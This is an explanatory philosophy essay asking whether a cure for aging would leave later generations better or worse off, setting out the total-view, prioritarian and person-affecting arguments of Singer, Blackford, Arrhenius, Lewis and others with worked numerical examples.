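# Would a cure for aging leave later generations better or worse off?

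## What the question asks and how to count the welfare of later generations

Life extension means lengthening human lives well beyond today's span by slowing, delaying or reversing senescence, the bodily deterioration that comes with age and raises the risk of disease and death. Biologists have extended the lives of worms, flies and mice in this way. If medicine did the same for people, it would affect more than the patients, because the planet can hold only so many people at once. Someone who lives to 160 instead of 80 takes up a place for another eighty years, in which a new person could have lived a whole life. The alternative, in which new people live those years, is called replacement.

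Suppose a treatment prevents the diseases of old age, and people commonly live to 150 or longer in good health. Would later generations be better or worse off than if nobody had invented it? The answer depends partly on facts about births, wealth and work. It also depends a good deal on what "better off" can mean when two possible futures contain different people, and different numbers of them.

### Long health, long frailty and immortality

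Han and de Magalhães (2026) write in *The ethics case for longevity science* that researchers aim to lengthen healthspan, the years a person lives before serious age-related decline, and to shorten the period of illness at the end. They warn against the "Tithonus error" of judging life extension by the fate of Tithonus, who in Greek myth received immortality without youth and withered forever. Talk of living to 150 tends to make people picture a similar fate, with decades in a nursing home.

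David Gems (2011), a biologist of ageing, was less sure in *Tragedy and delight* that anyone could shorten the period of late-life illness. He used the term compressed morbidity for the hope of protecting people from that illness without changing ageing itself, so that they stay well for longer and die at about the age they die now. He thought this unrealistic because ageing and its diseases are largely one process, and researchers who delay disease in laboratory animals also lengthen the animals' lives. He expected decelerated ageing instead. People would still die of cancer and dementia in similar numbers, only later, and their years of disability might increase even if the share of life spent disabled did not. Someone who would have been frail for the last 10 years of an 80-year life would then be frail for the last 20 years of a 160-year life.

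Animal studies have not settled the matter. Lamming (2026) points out in *Bench to bedside* that no lifespan study of rapamycin, the drug with the longest record, has yet tracked frailty across the lives of treated mice. He concludes only that the drug "probably" extends healthspan. Good health to 150 is therefore an assumption of the question, and some of the arguments change if it is false.

People with youthful bodies would still die from accidents, infections and violence, so the treatment is not a cure for death. Gems regarded even a complete halt to ageing as a very remote possibility. The difference between curing ageing and curing death matters especially for later generations, because a full planet where nobody died would have no room for anyone to be born.

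### What the science has achieved by late 2026

Results are strong in animals but preliminary in people. Experimenters have lengthened the lives of nematode worms tenfold and of mice by 50% (Han and de Magalhães). Gkioni and colleagues fed mice both trametinib and rapamycin, in groups of roughly 100 to 120 of each sex (*The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, 2025). By Lamming's tabulation, median lifespan rose by 27% in males and 35% in females, compared with 10% and 7% for trametinib alone. Semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic, added nearly 100 days to the median lifespan of female mice that began it in old age (US National Institutes of Health, *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model*, 2026), a gain of about 12% (Sagar, *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Drugs Can Slow Aging and Extend Life Span*, 2026). Marmosets on rapamycin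 lived some 15% longer in preliminary results, and a trial in pet dogs has not yet reported results. The human trials have measured outcomes other than lifespan. Those of rapamycin were small and short, with mixed results. In one, sedentary adults who exercised for 13 weeks while taking the drug managed fewer chair stands at the end than those on placebo. An experimental lung drug made patients' blood look younger on six "ageing clocks", models that estimate biological age from blood proteins (Öz, *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, 2026), in a 12-week trial of 43 patients (The News International, *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds*, 2026). The boldest approach is cellular reprogramming, which aims to return old cells to a younger state. In June, Ledford reported the first person treated in such a trial (*World-first*,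 2026). By October three people had received the treatment, which appeared safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision (Park, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, 2026).

A 35% gain would extend an 80-year life to 108 years, and a 50% gain would extend it to 120. Gems cites a tentative projection by the gerontologist Richard Miller of an average lifespan of 112 and a maximum of 140. An average of 150 would be a larger proportional gain than researchers have achieved in any mammal, and the independent experts consulted in November for *Scientists find ways to extend mice’s lives* (Afshar, 2026) saw no dramatic extension of human life coming soon. Han and de Magalhães also expect progress to be gradual, without a single breakthrough, giving societies time to adapt. The treatment is therefore hypothetical, though it now has some biological support.

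### Births, lifespans and the size of a population

All sides of the dispute rely on one identity. In a population that holds steady, with the same number of births every year and unchanging death rates,

**population = births per year × life expectancy**

If everyone died at exactly 80, people born in eighty different years would be alive at once, so 125 million births a year would give a population of 10 billion. People actually die at many ages, but the result still holds because each year's births contribute, over time, as many years of life as the number of babies multiplied by the average length of a life.

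If the population stays at a ceiling of 10 billion, a lifespan of 80 years allows 125 million births a year (10 billion ÷ 80), and a lifespan of 160 years allows 62.5 million. Over eight centuries, that comes to 100 billion births with the shorter lifespan and 50 billion with the longer one, but the total number of years lived is 8 trillion either way. Generational turnover, the rate at which younger generations replace older ones as they die, also halves, from 1.25% of the population a year to 0.625%.

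The identity relates three quantities but doesn't determine any of them, or whether there is a ceiling, where it lies, and whether people would keep to it. Replacement fertility is the number of children per woman, about 2.1 at present death rates, that keeps a population constant in the long run. If couples kept having that many children at the ages they have them now, births would stay at 125 million a year, and a doubling of lifespan would raise the population from 10 billion to 20 billion over the following eighty years. Births would fall to 62.5 million only if people had fewer children or had them much later, and what they would do is a question for demography. The moral problem is sharpest when the ceiling holds, because every extra life-year for one person is then a life-year that nobody else can have.

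### The same welfare in fewer lives

In *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius reduces the problem to a comparison of two outcomes. In outcome A, five billion people (the x-people) live for 100 years, and then another five billion (the y-people) live for 100 years. In outcome B, the x-people live for 200 years and the y-people never exist. Everyone has the same welfare per year in both outcomes.

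If that amount is one unit, a person's lifetime welfare (how well their whole life goes for them) is 100 units in A and 200 in B.

| | A: replacement | B: life extension | Higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 10 billion | 5 billion | A |
| Total welfare | 1 trillion units | 1 trillion units | equal |
| Average lifetime welfare | 100 units | 200 units | B |
| Average welfare at a moment | 1 unit a year | 1 unit a year | equal |
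| Lifetime welfare of those who exist either way (the x-people) | 100 units each | 200 units each | B |

"Better for later generations" can mean any of the comparisons of welfare in this table. Take the year 150. In A the people alive are y-people aged 50; in B they are x-people aged 150. A visitor who asked how well people were doing that year would notice no difference. If the visitor asked how their lives would go as wholes, the answer in B would be twice as high. And a visitor who asked how the y-people fared in B would get no answer, because there are none. In B there is no later generation at all, only the earlier one grown older. (A realistic version, with half as many births a year instead of none, softens this without removing it.)

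Which rows matter depends on the theory of value. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* uses N for the number of people who ever live and Q for their average lifetime welfare. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, N × Q, so A and B tie. On the average view, its value is Q, so B is better. B is also better on some other theories. Some philosophers set a critical level, a lifetime welfare that a new life must exceed before adding it makes the world better. Others count comparative harm, the amount by which a person is worse off than in another available outcome in which they also exist; the x-people suffer it in A.

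Arrhenius thinks there is much to say for treating A and B as equally good. Anyone who agrees must choose between life extension and replacement by working out which would in fact produce more total welfare. A small difference in the value of later years can then decide the answer. If years in the second century of a life are worth 0.9 units because the world has lost some of its freshness, total welfare in B drops to 950 billion units. That is below A, so replacement is better on the total view, even though average lifetime welfare in B is still 190 units against 100. If those years are instead worth 1.1 units, perhaps because experience makes people better at living, B has both higher total and higher average lifetime welfare. Peter Singer's well-known argument against a life-extending drug depends on later years being worth less, as in the first case.

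Some philosophers hold that parts of a good life, such as accomplishments or posthumous fame, belong to no particular date. In the pure case, Arrhenius assumes that A and B are equal in these respects. He also excludes any value a long life may have simply for being long, since that is the point in dispute. A reader who believes that a 200-year life allows projects that would be impossible in two 100-year lives is rejecting one of the table's assumptions rather than identifying a mistake in it.

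### Who the later generations would be

The last row of the table covers people who exist in both outcomes. In the pure case, they make up half of everyone who lives in A. In a real future, they would become rare within a few generations, for a reason Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, with bad effects throughout its life, though the life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a much better start. But waiting would not have been better for the child she actually has, because a child conceived years later would have grown from a different egg and sperm and been somebody else. For her actual child, the alternative to a poor start was no life at all. So her decision seems regrettable, yet it is hard to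 name anyone for whom it was worse. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

A cure for aging would have the same effect across the whole population. People who expected to live to 160 would marry at different ages, perhaps more than once, and have children later. They would keep jobs and houses that others would have had, which would change who met whom. Even a month's delay in conception normally produces a different child. A century or two after the treatment arrived, almost no one alive would have existed without it. Those people might find the world stagnant or wonderfully rich, but they could not truthfully say that they would have been better or worse off without the cure.

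Arrhenius calls people who exist in only one of the possible outcomes uniquely realisable, and he gives an example about length of life. A country can adopt an energy policy that lets its present citizens live longer but produces waste that shortens the lives of future people. Those future people exist only if the country adopts the policy. Otherwise, different people exist in their place and live as long and as well as the present citizens. Total welfare is the same either way because the gains and losses cancel. The policy doesn't deprive the future people of longer lives, since they wouldn't exist without it. Many would still object to it, and one ground for doing so is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view favours spreading the years evenly over giving more to the present citizens and fewer to their successors.

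In exceptional cases, the same future person would exist either way. In another of Arrhenius's examples, a woman can have two fertilised eggs implanted and bear two children who will each live about 100 years, or have only one of the eggs implanted and use a therapy that lets that child live to 200. That child would exist under both plans and would do better with the therapy. Arrhenius concedes that such cases will not be very common.

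How much this matters depends on whether an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. On a person-affecting view it cannot, so failing to create a person wrongs nobody, and the people with a stake in the treatment are mostly those alive when it arrives. Parfit proposed instead that if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is the worse one. This explains what is wrong with the girl's decision, since she has one child either way, without claiming that she harmed a child who would otherwise not exist. But the principle covers only choices in which the numbers match, so it does not apply to a choice between 125 million births a year and 62.5 million.

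## The argument that longer lives would lower total welfare

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Research into Aging* (1991) that scientists should not develop a life-extending drug, even one whose users would enjoy their extra years. In *Double your life span* (2007), the philosopher Russell Blackford quotes Singer's conclusion that "we should recommend against any further development of the anti-aging drug." Blackford carefully explains Singer's reasoning but thinks the conclusion is wrong.

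Singer's drug does nothing in the early decades of life. From middle age it slows ageing so much that the average lifespan rises from about 75 years to about 150. It does not restore youth. People in their second 75 years have roughly the health of people in their sixties or seventies today, and life may have lost some of its "freshness". For both reasons Singer supposes that the added years are a little less happy than the earlier ones, though still well worth having. He also supposes that limited resources force society to control its numbers with or without the drug, and that with the drug only half as many people can be born over a long period. (Blackford summarised these assumptions for IEET (2009), the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.)

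With the drug, people live the same number of years in total, but half of those years are now lived by old people, who enjoy them slightly less than the new people who would otherwise have been born. Total happiness therefore falls, so on the total view the world with the drug is worse.

With half as many births, women would still have about two children each, but at twice the age, for example at 38 and 42 instead of 19 and 21. Blackford made this point in the comments on *More Kids, Please* (2010), where the philosopher Jean Kazez had taken half as many births to mean one child per couple. *Life Extension?* (Kazez 2013) compares two miniature worlds, each starting from a single couple. In one, couples have two children at 30 and die at 90. In the other, they have two children at 50 and die at 150. Each world settles at six people alive at once, but over 240 years 18 people live in the first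 and only 10 in the second.

### A loss in total and a gain for each person

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary year is worth 10 units of happiness and a year in the second half of a long life is worth 8. Two consecutive 75-year lives contain 1,500 units in total, while one 150-year life over the same period contains 750 + 600 = 1,350. The drug therefore lowers total happiness by 150 units, or a tenth, even though the person who lives to 150 has 1,350 units instead of the 750 they would have had without it.

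Blackford's own figures, reported in Kazez's *Life extension, again* (2010), have the same proportions. Two billion people with 375 units each have 750 billion in total, while one billion people with 675 units each have 675 billion. Blackford calls the result seemingly paradoxical because every life goes better, yet average happiness on any given day also falls (from 10 to 9 in the invented numbers). Both can be true because a single day's average ignores how long each life lasts.

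On the total view, as in Arrhenius's comparison, even a very small decline in happiness is enough for longer lives to lower total welfare, because the extra years are then worse than the years a new person would have lived in their place. The standard for the individual is much lower, since the extra years need only be worth having.

Singer and Blackford both assume that extra happy years make a life better. Kazez questioned this by comparing the choice to a gift of 150 good books or 75 great ones. The larger collection may have more total value, but a reader might still prefer the great books. Blackford answered that the long life includes the short one, so the person gets the great books and more besides. That seems right as long as the first 75 years really are the same in both lives, and Kazez withdrew much of her objection once she understood that nobody had to give up a child. She still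 worried that if we judge a life by adding up its happiness, an extremely long life with only a little pleasure each day must eventually be better than any life of normal length, which is hard to believe. Douglas MacLean, in *Longevity*, doubts the adding-up for a different reason. He argues that after a normal life, one more beach holiday makes no difference to how valuable the life was, however much the person looks forward to it.

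### Are later years less happy?

Mark Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, accepted Singer's utilitarian method but disputed his facts. He cited research finding that people are, on average, happiest in the later years of life. In these studies, happiness falls until the late thirties or early forties and then rises, even though health is getting worse. If happiness kept rising past 75, Singer's own reasoning would favour the drug.

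The U has since changed. In *The declining mental health of the young and the global disappearance of the unhappiness hump shape in age* (2025), the economists David Blanchflower, Alex Bryson and Xiaowei Xu studied surveys from the United States and Britain and data from 44 countries. They found that unhappiness, which used to peak in middle age, is now highest among the young and declines steadily with age. This is because young people's mental health has worsened, both in absolute terms and relative to older people's.

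This helps Walker less than it first seems to. Old age now compares well with every earlier stage of life, and a new person's early decades look less happy than they did when Singer wrote, which lowers the value of replacement. But old age ranks higher largely because young people have become less happy. If whatever is troubling them is temporary, the advantage of age will shrink again. If it stays with them for life, they will be unhappy in old age too. A survey that compares age groups in a single year cannot show how any one person's happiness will change. The surveys also exclude the dead and tend to miss people in nursing homes.

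The oldest person on record died at 122, so nobody has data on people aged 140. In an earlier essay, *Universal Superlongevity*, Walker admits that the fact that 60-year-olds are happier than 40-year-olds does not prove 160-year-olds would be happier still, although he calls this the most straightforward extrapolation. Kazez was more doubtful that studies of people in their seventies and eighties reveal much about life at 135.

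The reliability of the extrapolation depends on why older people are happier. Blackford suspects that people around 40 are worn down by responsibilities, and that life improves when these ease. But someone who expects to reach 150 could hardly afford to retire at 65, so the relief might come at 120. The psychologist Laura Carstensen has proposed that older people are more content partly because they know their time is short and spend it on what matters most to them. A 70-year-old with eighty years ahead would not have that reason. On either account, the drug would stretch the U-shaped curve over the longer life. The average year would then be about as happy as it is now, and total happiness would be roughly the same with or without the drug. Walker's argument requires the contentment of old age to still begin at 65 and then last another 85 years. That could happen if, for instance, the contentment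 comes from experience or a steadier temperament, but the surveys do not show that it would.

*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* treats this kind of ignorance as a reason not to devote effort to ending ageing. But the same ignorance counts equally against Singer, who recommended stopping the research because of a small decline in happiness that nobody has observed, at ages nobody has reached in the health he describes.

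Walker's other reply, which he called "survival of the happiest", was that happier people would be more likely to take the drug. The unhappiest would more often refuse it or end their own lives, so over time happy people would account for a growing share of the years lived. This argument does not depend on how any one person changes with age.

To test this with the invented numbers, suppose half of all newborns have cheerful lives worth 10 units a year and half have gloomier lives worth 6, so the average year is worth 8. Only the cheerful take the drug, which gives them a second 75 years worth 8 units a year. One cheerful and one gloomy person then live 225 years between them and enjoy 1,350 + 450 = 1,800 units, which is again 8 a year. Selection cancels the loss of freshness because a long-lived person's extra year is worth as much as the average year of the newcomer it displaces. If the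 loss were slightly smaller, or the gap between cheerful and gloomy people slightly wider, the drug would raise total happiness.

So the mechanism can work, but its strength depends on how many people decline the drug and whether they do so because they are unhappy. Many might refuse on religious grounds or because the idea seems unnatural to them. Walker himself predicted that perhaps 80 percent or more of the first generation to grow up with such treatments would choose them, and there is little selection if nearly everyone takes the drug.

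### Freshness and the tedium of immortality

Singer assumed that freshness fades, but his argument works even if it fades only slightly. The best-known argument that it must fade is Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her. She has lived for 342 years, the last 300 of them at a physical age of 42, and no longer finds joy in anything. She eventually refuses another dose and dies.

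Williams thought Elina Makropulos's boredom was not just a matter of her temperament. He argued that people are kept going by "categorical desires", such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give them a reason to stay alive. The desire for a good dinner does not, because it matters only if one will be alive to eat it. If a person lives forever and her character stays fixed, everything that could mean something to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character keeps changing so that new things matter to her, it is unclear why she should now want that future, since it will satisfy the aims of somebody very unlike her.

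John Martin Fischer answered in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. A person may climb a mountain once to prove that she can, and have no wish to do it again. But good food, music, sex and prayer can satisfy people repeatedly if they space them out. He also thought that character could change over a very long life as it does over an ordinary one, gradually and for reasons the person accepts. Few twenty-year-olds regard their future at seventy as worthless because their tastes will be different by then. Walker imagines a long life full of variety, in which someone starts a fourth PhD at 140, climbs Everest at 180 and learns to fly at 220. Blackford doubts that freshness is such a great good. He remarks that everything is new for the first 25 years or so, but that there is a lot to be said for being older and knowing what you are doing.

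Williams was writing about an endless life, and he named no age at which tedium sets in. Someone could accept his argument and still expect to be absorbed in life at 150. His argument also supports Singer less than it first appears to. If character stays fixed, happiness may well decline, as Singer assumed. But if people stay interested by changing, their later years are not duller, and total happiness does not fall. An elderly person who has changed in this way may be almost a stranger to her younger self, which could matter to the younger self when she decides whether to take the drug. It does not matter on the total view, because a happy year counts the same whoever lives it.

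### Blackford's appeal to benevolence

Blackford is willing to grant Singer all the disputed facts. His first reply, in 2007, began with the person deciding whether to take the drug. She has good reason to want many more happy years. If everyone takes it, each of them is better off than they would have been without it, so individually sensible choices do not add up to a collective disaster. He wrote that there is "nobody to feel sorry for", and he could find no source for a duty to maximise happiness that would override this. This reasoning leaves out the people who would have been born if there were no drug. They are not worse off, since they never exist, but Singer's point was that the world still lacks the happiness they would have had.

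In 2009 Blackford argued that a benevolent person choosing between the two policies would try to produce "the most fortunate lives", which are the lives of 1,350 units. He supported this with a thought experiment, which he revisits in *Bailey on the life extension debate* (2010). A benevolent god who is not all-powerful can create either a planet of one billion people whose happiness averages 6 on a scale of 10, or a planet of six billion whose happiness averages 1.5. The second planet has more total happiness, 9 billion units against 6 billion. Blackford thinks the god should clearly create the first, because people value that whatever lives come into existence go well.

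The example is a strong objection to the total view in general but a weaker one to Singer's verdict on the drug. The inhabitants of the second planet are fairly miserable, which may be why it is a bad choice. In Singer's scenario, the people with short lives are as happy as anyone, at 10 units a year for 75 years. A person could reject the second planet and still think that two good lives of ordinary length are as valuable as one good life of 150 years.

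*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public, in which 69% preferred a population of 2 million living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years. The larger population would live 24 times as many years in total, so very few of the respondents who preferred the smaller one can have been adding up happiness as Singer did. But the preference began to reverse at lifespans of 150 years, the lifespan that Singer's drug would give. Respondents seem to have wanted everyone to have a full life, and cared less about extending lives beyond that.

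Giving up the total view also creates problems, and Singer has pressed one of them. Kazez illustrates it with two more planets, where everyone suffers constantly, with 10 units of misery each. One has a billion inhabitants and the other two billion. The god should obviously create the smaller population. But the lives go equally badly on both planets, so the god has a reason to prefer the smaller one only if the extra billion people's misery counts. Singer asks why, if the misery of people who need never exist counts against creating them, their happiness does not count in favour. Kazez could find no good answer and sided with Singer. One could avoid this conclusion by treating a life's suffering as a reason against creating it, but not its happiness as a reason for creating it. She pointed out that this leads towards David Benatar's conclusion that it is always better never to have been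 born.

A reader of her blog replied with a case in which adding up misery also gives the wrong answer. Either one person endures a billion units of torture, or two billion people each have a mild headache worth one unit. The torture adds up to less misery, so it counts as the better choice, which most people will find as hard to accept as Blackford's crowded planet. The misery argument does establish that the number of people matters, but not that adding up is the right way to take account of it.

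Another way to avoid the total view is to compare outcomes only by their effects on people who exist in both. Gregory Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, shows that such comparisons can be circular. In the first of his three worlds, person *a* has 2 units of welfare and *b* has 1. In the second, *b* has 2 and *c* has 1. In the third, *c* has 2 and *a* has 1. The second world is better than the first for *b*, the only person in both. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second for *c*, and the first is better than the third for *a*, so each world is worse than one of the others and none is best. Lewis considers this an extraordinarily serious drawback. He acknowledges that views like Singer's usually have their own problem, the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

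Blackford hoped that pluralism would avoid these problems. People value many things, he wrote, including wilderness, art, the quest for knowledge and the relief of suffering, and once morality has so many sources the paradoxes of utilitarianism "vanish". Parfit had already warned, in a paper addressed partly to Singer, that the difficulties "face most of those who give any weight to a utilitarian principle". A pluralist who cares about people's happiness gives such a principle some weight. Blackford later became less confident. In 2009 he thought it clear that the drug should go ahead and that Singer, on reflection, should agree. In Skeptic Ink's *Peter Singer on anti-aging research* (2013), he was "by no means sure" that there was a right answer, though he still thought his analysis at least as plausible as Singer's.

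### What Singer wrote in 2012

Blackford was responding there to a newspaper column in which Singer seemed to have become more favourable to the research. *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (Singer, 2012) discussed Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner for a cure for ageing. De Grey's central idea is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine lengthens lives fast enough for people to survive from each advance to the next. He believed that the first person to live to 1,000 was almost certainly less than twenty years younger than the first to live to 150.

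Singer raised two objections, that only the rich might benefit at first and that the population might grow faster, but he thought economic and technical progress might overcome both. He then returned to the question of his 1991 essay, whether it is better to have fewer people with longer lives or more people with shorter ones if the planet can support only so much human life. This time he offered a reason for preferring fewer, longer lives, because "only those who are born know what death deprives them of". He concluded that anti-ageing research was a better bet than areas of medicine that received far more funding, even if de Grey had only a small chance of being right.

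Singer didn't mention his earlier argument, and Blackford could not tell whether he had changed his mind or only wanted to start a debate. The new reason does not fit easily with the total view, on which the missing happiness of a person who is never born is a loss even if no one is there to notice it. It fits better if Singer had in mind the unhappiness that death causes the living. If lifespans double and the population stays constant, half as many people die each year, so there is half as much dying and grieving to subtract from the total. The 1991 scenario left out this reduction, which could outweigh a modest loss of freshness.

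Kazez, who took Singer to be making a point of this kind, doubted that the saving would be large. The very old people she had known were "remarkably cheerful" and did not worry much about dying. She objected to the long-lived world because the people living in it would have fewer different people to contribute ideas and talents. She was not concerned for the people who would never be born.

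## The argument that life-years should be shared among more people

For Lewis, the people who would never be born are the main reason to oppose life extension. Singer's argument depends on later years being less happy, but Lewis's does not. Even if people enjoyed their second century exactly as much as their first, he would still want more people to share the years. He argues in five steps:

1. The universe can supply only a finite amount of human life.
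2. Welfare counts for more in a life that has less of it, whoever lives that life.
3. A given span of years therefore does more good divided among many people than added to the lives of a few who already have lives worth living.
4. Life extension gives the years to the few.
5. So life extension is immoral.

Lewis bases the first step on physics. Better farming cannot produce unlimited food, settling other planets would add only a finite amount of room, and the universe will probably one day stop supporting life. That seems right, but the fourth step also includes a forecast that longer lives would mean fewer people. Lewis concedes that births are not timed to deaths and that one person who lived an extra century might deprive nobody, but he thinks some people would unavoidably be deprived if many lived that long. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*,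 instead suppose that a treatment adds 20 healthy years to each life while the number of people who ever live stays the same. In that case Lewis's principle favours the treatment, because people gain years and no fewer people live.

### Why a new life comes first

Like Parfit in the case of the 14-year-old girl, Lewis compares lives without asking whether the same people live them. He adds prioritarianism, and the combination gives a formula for the value V of a world in which N people ever live:

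**V = G(w₁) + G(w₂) + … + G(w_N)**

Here w₁ is the first person's lifetime welfare, w₂ is the second person's, and so on. G always rises but gets flatter as it does (it is increasing and strictly concave), so each extra unit of welfare adds to the moral value of a life, but less than the unit before it. If G were a straight line, the formula would be the total view.

The formula measures welfare over whole lives. If priority went to whoever is worse off at the moment, a frail 120-year-old would have a stronger claim to scarce life-saving treatment than a 10-year-old who had always been healthy and would be healthy again, which Lewis finds hard to believe.

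Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, explains why the formula puts new people first. He treats the welfare a person will have if she comes into existence as a series of units. The first unit has the highest moral value, the second slightly less, and so on. Ten more units for somebody who already has a good life count for little because they come after many others, while ten units that make up a new life count for more because they are that person's first. Holtug stresses that merely possible people have no special standing in this reasoning and come first only because they start from nothing.

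Suppose a year of life is worth one unit and G is the square root. A life of 70 years then scores about 8.37, so ten such lives score about 83.7. One life of 700 years contains as many years in total but scores only about 26.5, less than a third as much. To score as high as the ten short lives, every year of the long life would have to be ten times as good. The same function ranks the larger population higher in Arrhenius's comparison, on which the total view was neutral. Ten billion lives of 100 years score 100 billion, while five billion lives of 200 years score about 71 billion.

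### Priority for people who might never exist

Prioritarianism is most plausible when the same people exist either way. It seems better for ten people to have 49 units of welfare each than for five to have 100 and the other five nothing. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, accepts this but then changes the example so that the five people with nothing never exist, which leaves a choice between ten people with 49 units each and five with 100 each. The smaller population has more total welfare, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the larger one. Yet if prioritarians add up the square roots of each person's welfare, the ten people score 70 and the five score 50. Since a unit on Francis's scale is equivalent to a year of good life, this is very nearly a choice between ten lives of 49 years and five of 100.

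Parfit avoided the problem by restricting his principles of priority to cases in which the same people exist in every outcome. Francis argues that this is not enough. If one person has 100 units of welfare and a second has almost none, anyone who gives priority to the worse off must say it would be better for each to have about 50, even if a little welfare were lost in the transfer. A prioritarian who also denies that it is good to spread welfare over extra people would say that one person alone with 100 units is at least as good as two people with about 50. Together, these judgements imply that one person alone with 100 units is better than that same person with 100 units plus a second person with almost none. But the second person's life is still just worth living, and their existence does not make the first person worse off. Prioritarians cannot object to the inequality between the two,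 as egalitarians could, because they care how well off each person is, not how people compare with one another.

So prioritarians have to accept that spreading welfare more thinly over more people can be an improvement, or give up a principle that seems obvious. One such principle is that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. This helps Lewis persuade people who are already prioritarians. Others may take it as a reason to reject prioritarianism, and on the total view Arrhenius's two outcomes are equally good.

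The square root has extreme implications for population size. With it, a population of 101 people with one unit of welfare each is better than a population of ten people with 100 units each, although total welfare is 101 units instead of 1,000. Holtug calls this kind of result the super-repugnant conclusion, because even the total view would favor the larger population only if it had more total welfare. Lewis accepts this conclusion to a surprising degree. He suggests that doubling Britain's population would be worth halving its income per person, to roughly the level of Argentina or Latvia.

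Holtug once thought that this made prioritarianism worse than the total view as a theory of population, but he changed his mind because of what it implies about misery. If G is concave, a life with 50 units of misery does more harm than a life with 50 units of happiness does good. Creating a happy person therefore does not make up for creating an equally miserable one, as many people already believe. This also weakens the case for having more people, since some of them will be miserable. Kuruc and Manley make a related point in favour of long lives. If most experiences are good, a life with more of them is less likely to be bad overall, just as a large hand from a pack of mostly winning cards is less likely to lose than a small one. Lewis's comparisons leave out this risk because every life in them goes well.

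The legal scholar Adler (2009) describes a way to keep priority for the worse off without favouring a vast population of lives barely worth living. It deducts a fixed amount for every life, equal to the value G gives to a critical level. With the square root as G, the ten 70-year lives still rank above the 700-year life unless the critical level exceeds about 40 units. But a critical level that high implies that adding somebody who lives happily to 35 makes the world worse. Adler leans towards making no deduction and accepting the repugnant conclusion.

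Lewis also notes a technical limit on how strong the priority can be. The sums work only if a life with zero welfare has zero moral value, but some otherwise attractive choices of G, including the logarithm, are undefined at zero. With logarithms, the ten short lives come out well ahead if welfare is measured in years (42.5 against 6.6) but behind if it is measured in centuries (−3.6 against 1.9). A moral judgement cannot depend on the unit of measurement, so Lewis needs a function that gives weaker priority.

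### The existence lottery

Lewis offers a second version of the argument for people who think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. It starts from John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who in it they will be. In Lewis's version, everyone who could possibly exist takes part, and they do not know whether they will exist at all. After they agree on the rules, a lottery assigns each of them to one possible person. Those whose person comes into existence get that life, and the others get nothing.

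Suppose a treatment would extend life from 70 years to 700. If one person takes it, she lives 700 years and has no successors in that time. If she refuses, she and nine successors live for 70 years each. Ten people behind the veil of ignorance, not knowing which of the ten they will be, must choose between a certain 70 years and a one-in-ten chance of 700. Lewis thinks they would surely choose the certain 70.

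Both options offer 70 years on average, so the choice depends only on people's attitude to risk. Someone indifferent to risk would have no preference. Someone cautious who valued a lifespan by its square root would rate the certain 70 years at 8.37 and the gamble at 2.65, which are the formula's earlier scores divided by ten. The lottery uses the same formula, but the square root now represents caution about risk instead of moral priority.

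But a person might also prefer the certain 70 years because she expects her fifth century to be worth less to her than her first. The total view already accounts for how good the later years would be, so this preference does not show that a good year matters less because the person living it has already had many.

The 70 years are also appealing partly because they are certain. In the full lottery, which includes every possible person, nearly everyone will never exist whatever the rules are. If ten million people took part in the example, refusing the treatment would give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of 70 years, and taking it would give each a one-in-ten-million chance of 700. On the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who preferred the certain 70 years should prefer the shorter lives here too. Many people would probably find this choice much harder, since neither option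 is safe.

The lottery also assumes that people who never exist have lost something. A person who never exists has no height, rather than a height of zero, and it is not obvious that she has a welfare of zero either. Lewis thinks she does. He compares welfare to money in a bank where he has never opened an account, since he has zero money there even though no empty account exists. He also quotes Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who reply that a person must exist to have any level of welfare ("Wellbeing presupposes being").

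Adler explains the difficulty using a woman called Jill, who exists in one outcome but not in another. If the second outcome comes about, Jill is not worse off than she would have been, because she never exists. He still suggests, tentatively, that never existing can be worse for her. His test is whether fully informed, self-interested people would rather live Jill's life than not exist, though he admits that his analysis "might well founder on closer inspection". Lewis prefers to ask what a guardian angel would choose for Jill's sake. Both tests help explain how a life can be worth having, but they are less helpful in identifying who is worse off if nobody lives it, since a person who is never conceived has no interests for a guardian angel to consider.

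The first version of the argument does not need this assumption. As Holtug points out, one can use the formula to give priority to possible people without claiming that anyone benefits from coming into existence. If the lottery example fails, Lewis can still rely on the formula, but he loses the example most likely to persuade people who do not already accept it.

### Logan's sprint

If two lives of 40 years are better than one of 80, then four lives of 20 years should be better still, and eight of 10 years better again. If each life is scored by the square root of its length, the totals are 8.9, 12.6, 17.9 and 25.3, and they keep rising as the lives get shorter. Lewis calls this objection Logan's sprint, after *Logan's Run*, a science-fiction story in which the state kills everyone at a fixed young age. Under this formula, the best outcome seems to be a vast number of people who each live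 for a fraction of a second.

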